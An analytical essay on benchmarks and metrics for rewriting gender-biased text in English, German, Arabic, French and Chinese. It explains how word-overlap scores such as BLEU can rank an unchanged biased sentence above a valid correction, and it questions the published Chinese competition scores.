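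The benchmark also treats factual gender as something to remove. One of Sun and colleagues' examples is a headline about the manager of Manchester United, whose results "could cost him his job". They mark "them their job" as correct, although the headline is about a particular man. This fits their aim of helping people use the pronouns they want, and they say they aren't prescribing any form. But a high score shows only that a system can make the switch when someone asks for it, because the test doesn't measure whether the switch is appropriate.

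The control sentences don't fill this gap. Amrhein and colleagues ran three English systems on the 500 controls in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, and all three had an error rate of 0.00%, but these sentences are easy to leave unchanged because they contain nothing that the rules would rewrite. Doughman and Khreich's sentence about John and his laptop would be a harder control, because it contains a gendered pronoun that the system has to keep.

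### German: working backwards from fair text

German nouns for people usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and the words around them have to agree. According to *INCLUSIFY* (Pomerenke, 2022), writers who want to include everyone can name both forms ("Tänzer und Tänzerinnen" for dancers), merge them with a special character ("Rechnungsprüfer*innen" for auditors), or choose a neutral word ("Studierende" instead of "Studenten" for students). Amrhein and colleagues chose what they call gender-fair language, which mentions all genders explicitly.

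Rewriting rules are much harder to write for German than for English. "Leiter", for example, can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the leader needs a gender-fair form. Amrhein and colleagues instead collected German web sentences that already contained gender-fair forms, to serve as the correct answers, and used translation software to turn them into English and back into German. English nouns rarely mark gender, and in a sample of 100 sentences the software's German output used the masculine about 90% of the time. "Rechnungsprüfer*innen" would typically become "auditors" and then the masculine "Rechnungsprüfer".

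The method relies on the translation software being biased, so that each round trip turns a human-written sentence into a biased one. The biased version serves as the source and the original as the reference. The researchers obtained 8.8 million such pairs and trained a network to turn the biased version into the fair one.

Translating a sentence twice also changes words unrelated to gender, so Amrhein and colleagues inserted only the resulting masculine forms into the original sentence. They also had a German language model write more sentences with singular forms, which were rare in the web data, and adjusted the translation software so it could produce more feminine forms.

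The test used 1,200 sentences with gendered forms from TIGER, a collection of German news articles from the 1990s, balanced between masculine and feminine and between singular and plural, plus 300 control sentences. It compared the network with an earlier rule-based system by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel, again using word error rates.

| System | Gendered sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
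| Unchanged sentences | 20.56% | 0.00% |
| Rule-based system | 15.01% | 0.17% |
| Network, basic round-trip data | 17.95% | 0.13% |
| Same, with unrelated changes removed | 16.36% | 0.29% |
| Network with all improvements | 13.18% | 0.17% |

The best network removed about 36% of the original difference, compared with 95% or more in English. It introduced few errors into the controls, where the error rate was 0.17%, or roughly one word in 600. The 13.18% may overstate its mistakes somewhat, because German has several acceptable gender-fair forms and the test compares each output with only one reference. But when Amrhein and colleagues examined outputs directly, they concluded that their model was far from perfect.

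The rule-based system did better than the network on masculine forms, with an error rate as low as 7.81%. On feminine forms its error rate was as high as 22.22%, which is worse than leaving the text unchanged. Amrhein and colleagues think the rules didn't cover these forms. A test of only masculine generics would have missed this weakness and might have ranked the rule-based system first.

As in the English benchmark, some of the singular forms refer to real people, and the system has to rewrite those too. Amrhein and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that the input might be a machine translation that gives someone the wrong gender. That is a good reason to distrust the gender in translated text, but a weaker reason to distrust it in a newspaper article about a particular woman.

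### Do readers notice the difference?

Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers whether they found the rewritten text fairer, which the error rate of 13% doesn't measure. They recruited the volunteers through groups that campaign against gender discrimination. Of the volunteers, 141 were women, 82 were non-binary, 55 were men, and 16 chose another description.

Each participant read six paragraphs from unrelated texts. Each paragraph was either the original, the network's rewrite, or a rewrite by one of the researchers. Nobody saw the same paragraph twice or knew which version they were reading. Participants rated their agreement that each paragraph was gender-fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

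The originals had an average rating of 1.79, the network's versions 2.93, and the human versions 3.98. The network closed about half the gap between the originals and the human versions, but its average was just below the middle of the scale. Results varied widely between paragraphs. In one, the network raised the rating from 1.27 to 1.86, while the human version reached 4.03. In another, the network raised it from 2.18 to 3.71, close to the human version's 4.01.

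About 68% of the volunteers disagreed that they would rather read an error-free text with ordinary masculine forms than a gender-fair one with mistakes. This is useful evidence about the people who would most want such a tool, but Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to German speakers in general. The researchers also didn't ask whether the rewritten paragraphs kept their meaning, which a successful correction must do.

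### A German benchmark that scores suggestions

Pomerenke also started from text that was already inclusive, but created the biased versions alone and by hand. The resulting benchmark has 400 German web sentences, 169 of which need no correction. With so many controls, it reflects an editing tool's work more realistically than a test where every sentence is wrong.

Pomerenke rejects BLEU for this task because most words should stay the same, and choosing the right replacement for a biased word matters much more than any other change. A sentence with one biased word usually has about five acceptable corrections and rarely more than 20. Pomerenke's solution is to let a system return a ranked list of suggestions and to score it on where the reference appears in the list. With the reference at rank $r$, the score is:

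$$s(r) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + e^{-r})^{100}}$$

The top three places earn almost full marks, fifth place earns about 0.49, and tenth place earns almost nothing. Pomerenke also converts all the special characters to an asterisk, so a system is not penalized for using a colon or an underscore.

This scoring is closer to how people use a writing assistant, and it penalizes systems less when a language allows several good answers. The task is still difficult. Pomerenke's own system found 89% of the biased words, and 82% of the words it flagged were biased, but its top five suggestions included the reference in only 44% of cases.

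### Arabic: four versions of each sentence

In Arabic, words that refer to the speaker or the listener often change with that person's gender. The 2022 shared task used sentences from film subtitles, and systems had to rewrite each one for every combination of male and female speaker and listener. In the Arabic version of one sentence, "Really glad to know you ladies," the word for "glad" depends on the speaker's gender, and the words for "you" and "ladies" change if the listeners are men. One of the four versions is always identical to the source.

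The system receives the target gender, so unlike in the English test, it doesn't have to determine whether the source is biased. The annotators could only change a word's form or replace it with another word, which kept every version the same length as its source. These limits explain much of the annotators' high agreement. The limits also exclude non-binary people, as Alhafni and colleagues acknowledge.

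Professional linguists annotated 5,000 new sentences for the final test. The organizers then added rewritten copies to balance the genders, which brought the total to 7,318. Of these, 2,818 (38.5%) contain no words that depend on the speaker's or listener's gender and should stay unchanged in all four versions.

The official score compares edits instead of whole sentences. Precision, $P$, is the share of a system's edits that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of the necessary edits that it made. A formula called F0.5 combines them and gives more weight to precision:

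$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R}$$

A system that returned every sentence unchanged would make none of the necessary edits, so its recall and F0.5 would both be 0. This is a big advantage over word-overlap scores. Alhafni and colleagues don't report a word error rate for unchanged sentences, but their word counts allow an estimate. In each of the four target versions, 3,076 of the 52,702 words differ from the source, so returning the source would get about 94% of the words right.

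Five teams took part. The last row shows an earlier system that the organizers had described in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | BLEU | F0.5 without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo Team | 76.26 | 72.27 | 75.42 | 94.89 | 83.76 |
| Qaddoumi | 56.49 | 77.06 | 59.68 | 88.53 | 63.35 |
| UDEL-NLP | 57.10 | 68.61 | 59.08 | 91.02 | 70.22 |
| CasaNLP | 51.05 | 84.60 | 55.45 | 86.06 | 87.04 |
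| Distinguishers | 20.93 | 19.03 | 20.52 | 84.89 | 20.41 |
| Earlier system | 88.50 | 84.98 | 87.78 | 97.62 | 87.65 |

No team beat the earlier system, which had scored 88.42 on its original test and did almost as well on the new sentences. Cairo Team won the competition largely because of its precision. Its program first identified the words that had to change, then took only those words from the sentence its language model had written. It discarded the model's other changes, which is desirable in this task.

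The table also shows that BLEU is a poor measure of whether a system made the necessary edits. Distinguishers made fewer than a fifth of them and still had a BLEU score of almost 85. Cairo Team's BLEU was only 10 points higher, although its F0.5 was 55 points higher.

Scoring edits has a different problem, which is that any unexpected change counts as an error, however trivial. When Alhafni and colleagues removed punctuation from the outputs, CasaNLP moved from fourth place to first, and its precision rose from 51.05 to 87.72. Most of its edits that the official score had counted as wrong were evidently punctuation changes, which might annoy a user but have nothing to do with gender. I wouldn't use the official ranking to judge how well the teams handled gender in Arabic.

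### French: an older Claude model barely beats an untouched sentence

Doyen and Todirascu's French test is the only one of the four to include a large general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. They took 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and wrote a gender-neutral version of each by hand. Replacing a plural noun with a collective noun such as "lectorat" (readership), which is singular, often means changing the verbs, adjectives and pronouns too.

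Their rule-based system looks up the masculine noun in a dictionary of 315 collective nouns, makes the replacement, and adjusts the words that depend on it. They also trained two small language models, T5 and M2M100, on the output of these rules. Then they tested Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, with three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt asked it to make the sentence inclusive by replacing masculine generics with collective nouns.
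- The dictionary prompt also named the noun to replace and the collective noun to use.
- The correction prompt gave it the output of the rule-based system and asked it to correct the grammar.

All three included three worked examples. Besides word error rate and BLEU, Doyen and Todirascu report cosine similarity, which converts two sentences to lists of numbers to compare their meaning. A higher value means the output is closer in meaning to the reference.

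| System | Word error rate | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sentences | 12.53% | 81.8 | 97.2 |
| Rule-based system | 3.81% | 92.9 | 99.1 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 5.49% | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| M2M100, fine-tuned | 5.41% | 90.7 | 98.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, plain prompt | 12.29% | 82.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, dictionary prompt | 4.45% | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correction prompt | 10.14% | 85.3 | 98.1 |

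With the plain prompt, Claude 3 Opus reduced the difference in words between the original sentences and the references by only about 2%. It beat the unchanged sentences by one BLEU point, but its cosine similarity to the references was slightly lower. On the Wikipedia half, it did worse than the unchanged sentences on all three scores, with a BLEU of 80.2 against 80.7 and a word error rate of 13.87% against 12.61%. Scoring close to the unchanged sentences doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed little, because a rewritten sentence and an untouched one can get the same score for different reasons.

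When the dictionary prompt gave Claude 3 Opus the collective noun to use, its BLEU score rose by almost 11 points, and it passed the rule-based system. The model could clearly handle the French grammar. The improvement suggests that its main difficulty was choosing the noun, or at least choosing the same noun as the researchers. Their dictionary offers four replacements for "soldats" (soldiers), including "armée" (army) and "régiment" (regiment), but each test sentence has only one reference.

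But some of the model's choices were poor. In a sentence about a king paying his debt to the merchants of Lübeck, it replaced "marchands" (merchants) with "négoce" (trade or business), so the debt is no longer owed to people. Doyen and Todirascu count 238 semantic errors for the plain prompt, far more than for the other systems. They suggest that the model chose unsuitable or non-existent collective nouns because the prompt left it free to do so.

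That count needs some caution because people labelled the errors of the rule-based and fine-tuned systems, while GPT-4o mini labelled Claude's by comparing each output with the reference. The researchers reviewed a selection of the labels and acknowledge that the two sets of counts aren't directly comparable. A judge that starts from the reference could easily mark a different but acceptable noun as an error. Before discussion, even the human annotators agreed on only 55% of the semantic errors in the Wikipedia sentences and 27% of those in the European Parliament sentences.

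The other systems had more trouble with grammar. The annotators found 169 errors of word form or agreement in the rule-based output, 163 for M2M100 and 143 for T5. Prompting a language model to correct the grammar lowered BLEU from 92.9 to 85.3. In one case, Claude 3 Opus changed "la rébellion cachée" (the hidden rebellion) to "les rebelles cachés" (the hidden rebels, masculine), which restored the form that the rules had removed. Its prompt mentioned grammar but not keeping the sentence neutral.

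The French task also casts doubt on the assumption that gendered wording can be changed without changing the meaning. One worked example in the plain prompt, given as a correct answer, replaces "manifestants" (protesters) with "manifestation" (protest), so the accusations now come from an event instead of from people. A model that avoided this replacement would lose points, even if its own wording was more faithful to the source.

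### Results for newer models

Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, so its French scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The most recent rewriting studies also use older models. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, from May 2026, tests Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The ProText outputs from Kotek and colleagues date from April 2025. There appear to be no published scores on the English, German, Arabic or French tests for any model released in 2026.

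A current model would very likely do well on the English sentences, since small networks were already nearly perfect on them in 2021. The French test would be more interesting to repeat, ideally with several references for each sentence and the same plain prompt. The prompt matters a good deal. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) also found this for Italian in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*. Worked examples were crucial in their tests, and small fine-tuned models could do well.

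The instructions in newer studies also leave more to the model's judgement. The May 2026 study tells models to avoid gendered terms "unless necessary", which leaves room for factual gender, whereas the English systems from 2021 replaced every "he" and "she". In ProText, the models sometimes handled gender well without any such instruction. When a customer mentioned a gift for "my husband", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about a gift for "their husband". It kept the husband's gender, which the text stated, and didn't guess the customer's.

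## What do word-overlap scores reward?

A word-overlap score compares an output with a reference but not with the source, so a system gets the same credit for a word it left in place as for one it chose. Researchers developed BLEU and METEOR for translation, where this hardly matters because an untranslated Chinese sentence shares almost nothing with an English reference. It matters more in sentence correction, where the source often already contains most of the reference.

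Word-overlap scores can rank a system that leaves a biased sentence unchanged above one that corrects it. In an invented example, the source is "Every engineer should bring his laptop to the meeting", and the reference replaces "his" with "their". One system returns the source unchanged, and another writes "All engineers should bring a laptop to the meeting", which is a good correction. The unchanged sentence scores higher on every common overlap metric because it differs from the reference by one word, while the correction differs by three.

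### How the scores work

The simplest of these scores is word error rate, which compares the number of word changes still needed with the length of the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of replacements, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. The unchanged source needs one replacement in nine words, so its error rate is 11%. The valid rewrite needs three ("All", "engineers" and "a"), so its error rate is 33%.

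BLEU measures how many of the output's words, and how many of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges of translation. They limit how often a word can count, so an output that repeats "the" seven times gets credit for only two of them if the reference contains two. The counts for the example, leaving out the full stop, are:

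| Sequence length | Unchanged source | Valid rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8/9 | 6/9 |
| 2 words | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| 3 words | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| 4 words | 2/6 | 1/6 |

BLEU multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the output is too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

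The $p$ values are the fractions in the table, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. Both outputs have nine words, like the reference, so neither gets a length penalty. On a scale from 0 to 100, the unchanged source scores 59.7 and the valid rewrite scores 35.5.

ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed for summaries, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the score is:

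$$R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall, $R$, is the number of words shared in order divided by the length of the reference, $m$. Precision, $P$, divides the same number by the length of the output, $n$. The general formula can weight one more than the other, but this version weights them equally. The unchanged source shares eight words in order with the reference and gets 0.89, while the valid rewrite shares six and gets 0.67. The score has little to do with meaning. In one of Lin's examples, the output "the gunman kill police" gets 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", even though it reverses who killed whom.

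METEOR is more forgiving about wording. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, match words that are identical, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. They combine precision and recall with most of the weight on recall, and subtract a penalty if the matched words are scattered:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}} \left(1 - 0.5 \left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

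In METEOR, a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words. The unchanged source has eight matches in two chunks and scores 0.88. The valid rewrite gains a match because "engineers" and "engineer" have the same stem, so it has seven matches in two chunks and scores 0.77. The gap is narrower with METEOR, but the unchanged source still scores higher.

Three more outputs make the problem clearer:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Word error rate |
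|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every engineer should bring **his** laptop to the meeting (unchanged) | 59.7 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Every engineer should bring **her** laptop to the meeting | 59.7 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Every engineer should bring **a** laptop to the meeting | 59.7 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 11% |
| **All engineers** should bring **a** laptop to the meeting | 35.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 33% |
| Every engineer should bring their laptop to the **party** | 86.3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 11% |

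The top three rows, an untouched sentence, a gender swap and a valid correction, are identical on all four scores. The output in which the engineers go to a party has the highest BLEU score. Its lead is so large partly because its wrong word comes last and so breaks only one word sequence of each length, while a wrong word in the middle breaks up to four.

Scoring a whole test set doesn't cancel out the credit for copying, because some systems copy much more than others and gain on sentence after sentence. Papineni and colleagues would object to scoring single sentences like this, since they designed BLEU to add up the counts for all sentences before dividing. They expected accidents of wording to cancel out when every system is scored against the same references, which is reasonable for differences in style between translators.

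The evidence that these scores agree with human judgement also comes from translation. For Chinese-to-English systems, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings and BLEU 0.817, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Those correlations used average scores for whole systems, and METEOR's correlation for individual sentences was only 0.331. The raters were judging accuracy and fluency, so we can't infer even from the high correlations that a better score means less gender bias.

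### Why a test needs the score for doing nothing

An unchanged sentence scores higher when less of it needed changing. If the example had 85 words instead of nine, with one wrong pronoun in the middle, returning it unchanged would give a BLEU score of 97.0. A system that scored 95 on such a test would look excellent but score lower than one that changed nothing.

The English and French tests include this baseline, as does the work on Arabic. On the development set for Alhafni and colleagues' Arabic system, the "Do Nothing" baseline got a BLEU score of 89.36. Their weakest trained model scored 93.31 and their best 98.05, less than nine points above the baseline.

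As with the English error rates, the share of the possible improvement is a clearer measure. The weakest model gained 3.95 of the 10.64 points available above the baseline, or 37%, and the best gained 82%.

Three of the five teams in the 2022 Arabic competition had BLEU scores below the earlier corpus's baseline of 89.36. The competition used different sentences, with somewhat more gendered words (11.7%, against 9.7% in the earlier corpus), so its own baseline was probably a little lower. Even so, one or two teams may well have scored worse than an untouched copy. CasaNLP, which scored 86.06, is a likely candidate. Punctuation errors lowered its score, which was 97.18 when punctuation was ignored.

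For Chinese, neither Zhang and colleagues in 2023 nor Li and colleagues in 2025 report a BLEU score for unchanged copies of the source sentences. The best clue is that Davinci, the one GPT-3 model without fine-tuning, edited cautiously and scored 0.776 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unchanged copies would probably have scored well too. The human corrections in the test set are only about 6% longer than their sources, so BLEU's penalty for short outputs would have lowered the copies' score by only about 5%. The three fine-tuned models, which scored between 0.288 and 0.364, were therefore probably far below this baseline.

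Copying the source scores especially well against some of CORGI-PM's corrections. In these, the annotator kept the biased sentence and added a comment, so the reference contains the whole source. If the comment is as long as the sentence, every word of an unchanged copy matches the reference, and the copy loses points only for being too short. It scores 36.8 on BLEU and 0.67 on ROUGE-L. A system that rewords the sentence to remove the bias loses the same points for length and more for each word it changes.

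The baseline is easy to report, since it only requires running the scoring program on the source sentences. But it can't distinguish between the top three rows of the table above, so it would help to also report how many outputs are identical to their sources, which is equally easy to calculate.

### The Chinese scores don't fit together

The Chinese results have a further problem, visible only in the separate scores. The last column shows the average, calculated with the formula that the 2025 organizers used for their ranking. The averages for the 2023 models are calculated here from the published figures.

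| System | Year | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, no training | 2023 | 0.776 | 0.879 | 0.205 | 0.620 |
| Babbage, fine-tuned | 2023 | 0.359 | 0.504 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Curie, fine-tuned | 2023 | 0.364 | 0.506 | 0.434 | 0.435 |
| ZZU-NLP (winner) | 2025 | 0.013 | 0.417 | 0.452 | 0.294 |
| Cloud Lab | 2025 | 0.009 | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.265 |

If these numbers were comparable, an untrained GPT-3 model would have beaten the 2025 winner by more than two to one. The change in test sentences between the two years can't explain the pattern, because METEOR and ROUGE-L are broadly similar for Curie and ZZU-NLP, while BLEU is 28 times higher for Curie.

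The winner's BLEU of 0.013 is hard to reconcile with its ROUGE-L of 0.452. If half of its words matched the reference, which would be in line with that ROUGE-L, its sequences of two to four words would have to match at an average rate of about 0.4% to produce that BLEU. Such a low rate is hardly possible for a system that rewrites a sentence while keeping most of its content. Short outputs don't explain the low BLEU either, because the winner's ROUGE-L precision and recall are almost equal (0.464 and 0.452), so its outputs were about as long as the references.

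Davinci's scores conflict in the opposite direction. Its BLEU score of 0.776 means that most of its four-word sequences also occur in the references. But its ROUGE-L score means that the longest series of words appearing in the same order in both texts covers only about a fifth of the sentence. Both scores could be correct only if the annotators had rearranged large blocks of words within the sentences.

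Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to cautious edits, which they say help on precision-focused scores such as BLEU and METEOR. That explanation doesn't fit METEOR, which in its original form gives recall nine times the weight of precision. It doesn't fit ROUGE-L either, because Davinci's precision on that score was also low, at 0.211 against Babbage's 0.310.

### What counts as a word in Chinese

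A more likely explanation is that the scores used different units. All four formulas count words, so a program must first divide each sentence into words. Even in English, how it does this affects the score. If the full stop in the engineer example counts as a word, the unchanged source's BLEU score rises from 59.7 to 65.8.

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the choice of how to split text matters much more. A program can use segmentation software to split the text into words or treat each character as a unit. If it does neither and splits only at spaces, as many programs do for English, a whole sentence becomes a single "word", which matches the reference only if the two sentences are identical.

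One of CORGI-PM's own examples shows how large the differences can be. The source is 清洁阿姨一边扫地一边赞扬, roughly "The cleaning auntie gave praise while sweeping the floor." The annotator's correction replaces 清洁阿姨 (cleaning auntie) with 清洁工 (cleaner). An unchanged copy of the source would get these scores, leaving out the full stop:

| Unit | Units in source and reference | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
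| Characters | 12 and 11 | 67.0 | 0.87 |
| Words | 6 and 5 | 50.8 | 0.73 |
| Whole sentence | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Scores are highest when the text is split into characters, because 清洁阿姨 and 清洁工 share their first two. When the text is split into words, 清洁工 is a single word that doesn't occur in the source. Leaving the text unsegmented lowers BLEU more than the other scores. Banerjee and Lavie point out that BLEU is zero whenever one of its four fractions is zero, and an unsegmented sentence is a single unit, so it has no longer sequences to match.

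The 2025 scores are what we would expect if the organizers' program calculated METEOR and ROUGE-L on characters or words but BLEU on unsegmented sentences. We infer this because neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues say how the text was divided for scoring. Li and colleagues mention a segmentation program, Jieba, but only for counting the words in the corpus.

If the inference is right, BLEU had almost no effect on the competition's scores. It contributes about 0.004 to the winner's 0.294, and the rest comes from METEOR and ROUGE-L. Averaging only those two would raise the winner's score to 0.435 for the same output. A good part of the task's apparent difficulty may therefore come from the scoring program.

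Segmentation is a less satisfying explanation for the 2023 scores. The mistake would have to be in ROUGE-L this time. That is possible. For example, the ROUGE-L code by Vedantam (2015), in *rouge.py*, expects text split at spaces, and a user who gave it unsegmented Chinese would get no warning. However, there is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues used this code. More importantly, treating whole sentences as units would make precision and recall about equal for every model. They are about equal for Davinci (0.211 and 0.203), but Babbage has a precision of 0.310 and a recall of 0.716. Unsegmented text could explain Davinci's score only if its outputs were processed differently from those of the fine-tuned models. An ordinary mistake in the table seems just as likely.

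Output length also affects overlap scores. Precision divides the number of shared words by the length of the output, while recall divides it by the length of the reference. Babbage's recall is 2.3 times its precision, which suggests that its outputs were on average more than twice as long as the references. Ada and Curie show the same pattern. Perhaps the fine-tuned models kept generating text after finishing the correction, which would lower their BLEU scores however well they corrected the bias.

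Cloud Lab may have had a milder version of this problem in 2025. Its ROUGE-L recall of 0.461 was slightly better than the winner's, but its precision was only 0.367. It prompted the model to return an evaluation of the sentence as well as a rewrite, so the outputs may have included remarks that weren't in the references.

METEOR's tolerance for different wording probably doesn't help much in Chinese either. In *Meteor*, Lavie and Agarwal (2007) extended the score to Spanish, French and German, where they could match stems but not synonyms. Zhang and colleagues mention that METEOR uses WordNet, an English dictionary of synonyms, but they don't mention a Chinese equivalent. Without one, a correction that uses a synonym gets no more credit from METEOR than from BLEU.

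### Scoring only the edits

The Arabic tests score edits, which removes most of the reward for copying. Alhafni and colleagues used the MaxMatch scorer, which identifies the edits that turn the source into the reference and the edits the system made. The same change can often be described in more than one way, since replacing two neighbouring words can count as one edit or two. The scorer picks the description that best matches the reference edits, then calculates F0.5. The "Do Nothing" baseline gets 0, although its precision counts as 100% because it makes no wrong edits.

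In the engineer example, the only reference edit is "his" to "their". The unchanged source and the version with "her" both rightly get an F0.5 of 0. The valid corrections "a laptop" and "All engineers should bring a laptop" also get 0, because neither contains the expected edit. The party sentence contains that edit and one wrong edit, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F0.5 is 0.56. Edit scoring no longer rewards a system that does nothing, but it still scores a sentence with a changed meaning higher than a valid correction in unexpected words.

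This is tolerable in the Arabic test, where different annotators nearly always wrote the same correction. Edit scoring with one reference would probably reject most good corrections in CORGI-PM, whose annotators varied their wording on purpose. It would suit the English pronoun tests better.

### Adding more references

The other remedy is to have several people correct each sentence. BLEU then counts a sequence if it occurs in any of the references, while ROUGE-L and METEOR use the reference that matches best.

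Suppose a second annotator had written "All engineers should bring their laptops to the meeting." Adding this second reference raises the BLEU score for "All engineers should bring a laptop to the meeting" from 35.5 to 59.7. The unchanged source still scores 59.7, because no good reference will contain "his". The valid rewrite therefore only ties with the unchanged source, and it would need a third reference, with "a laptop", to score higher.

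Extra references mostly raise the scores of good corrections, but a test needs more of them when a sentence can be corrected in more ways. Three or four might be enough for a single pronoun, but people could correct a sentence expressing a belief about women in dozens of ways, and each additional reference takes as much work to write as the first. In Papineni and colleagues' test, the same human translator got a BLEU score of 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four, so results with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

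Papineni and colleagues found that one reference per text was enough to rank five translators (three machines and two people), provided the references came from different translators. CORGI-PM had six annotators, so it may meet that condition. But the five translators' scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 against two references, while the top four teams in the Chinese competition were within 0.006 of one another. A single reference can therefore be enough to distinguish a professional translator from a poor program but too imprecise to distinguish four similar systems.

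With even one more reference per sentence, researchers could calculate the human score that the Chinese benchmark lacks by scoring each person's corrections against the other's, as Lin does for summaries.

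## How can a test tell whether the bias is gone?

A word-overlap score compares an output with a human correction, so it can't show whether the output is still biased. To check that, researchers examine the output itself using lists of gendered words, trained classifiers, prompted language models and human raters. All four methods produce errors. In a test of correction, the most damaging error is to pass a sentence that is still biased, because a failed correction then counts as a success.

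### Word lists

The simplest check searches the output for words such as "he", "chairman" or "mothers". This works for the English pronoun tests, where the system has to replace every "he" and "she", so any that remain are mistakes. It fails when a gendered word can be factual, because matching words against a list doesn't show whether "his" refers to John or to programmers in general.

Testing against a word list also confuses gendered words with biased claims. The approved revision of the "soured woman" sentence would fail because it still contains "she", while "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility" would pass.

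In CORGI-PM, annotators found no bias in about four out of five of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues had selected for their gendered vocabulary, which gives a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. A filter like this is good enough for finding candidate sentences but would be a poor way to judge corrections.

Lists of gendered words can also miss relevant terms. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) examines translation scores based on gender terms annotated in advance. In each of its benchmarks, at least 20% of the samples went unevaluated because the annotations didn't cover them. The share would probably be higher for corrections, since a good correction often replaces the expected word with one that isn't on the list.

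### Trained classifiers and false credit

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up on phrasing as well as single words. Zhang and colleagues trained several on CORGI-PM. One that used BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text, found 66.2% of the biased test sentences and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the unbiased ones.

Suppose this detector judges a system that returns every biased sentence unchanged. It would miss 33.8% of them, so a system that did nothing would appear to have corrected about a third of the test. More generally, the share of outputs that pass is:

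$$m = p(1 - f) + (1 - p)(1 - r)$$

Here $p$ is the true share of outputs that are free of bias, $r$ is the detector's recall (the share of biased sentences it finds), and $f$ is the share of unbiased sentences it wrongly flags. With BERT's figures, the equation becomes $m = 0.338 + 0.647p$. A system that really corrects half of the sentences would score 66%, and a true improvement of 10 percentage points would raise the score by 6.5 points.

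The detection task at NLPCC 2025 shows how a detector can also fail in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues list the precision and recall of the top four systems. The test appears to contain 100 biased and 100 unbiased sentences, so we can work out how many each system flagged. The last two columns below apply the formula to a system that corrects nothing and one that corrects everything.

| Detector | F1 | Pass rate if nothing is corrected | Pass rate if everything is corrected |
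|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2023) | 0.790 | 34% | 98% |
| XLNet (2023) | 0.824 | 28% | 97% |
| ZZU-NLP (2025) | 0.850 | 9% | 77% |
| Cloud Lab (2025) | 0.720 | 1% | 24% |
| YNU-HPCC (2025) | 0.714 | 20% | 56% |
| Prompt (2025) | 0.712 | 0% | 19% |

Team Prompt's system had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.552. If 55% of the test sentences had been biased, labelling every sentence biased would have given that result. With an even split of biased and clean sentences, the system must have flagged about 181 of the 200, including 81 clean ones. If it were used to judge corrections, it would reject every biased sentence left unchanged, but also four out of five good corrections.

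F1 hides this problem because a system that calls every sentence biased scores 0.667 on an evenly split test. Scores of 0.71 or 0.72 are therefore only a little better than no detection. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.653 for the organizers' baseline, slightly below 0.667. Cloud Lab's many false alarms may come from its training, since Wu and colleagues describe fine-tuning their detector on 4,172 biased sentences and mention no unbiased ones for this task.

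The gap between the last two columns matters more than F1 for judging corrections, because it determines how clearly a detector separates good systems from bad ones. The gap is 68 points for the 2025 winner and 69 for XLNet, another older model that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2023. The test sentences differ, so this doesn't prove that detectors stopped improving, but a detector with a higher F1 isn't necessarily better at judging corrections.

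Solving the formula for $p$ would undo the errors only if the detector makes the same mistakes on corrected sentences as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful. A partly corrected sentence has probably lost its most obvious signs of bias, so it should be harder to catch than the original.

The detector may also wrongly flag good corrections more often than the table suggests. In CORGI-PM's test set, biased sentences average 85 characters and unbiased ones 53, so a detector could learn to treat length as a sign of bias. It might then flag the human corrections, which average 90 characters. Running the detector on those corrections would show whether this happens, but the published detection results cover only original sentences.

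### A classifier for neutral wording

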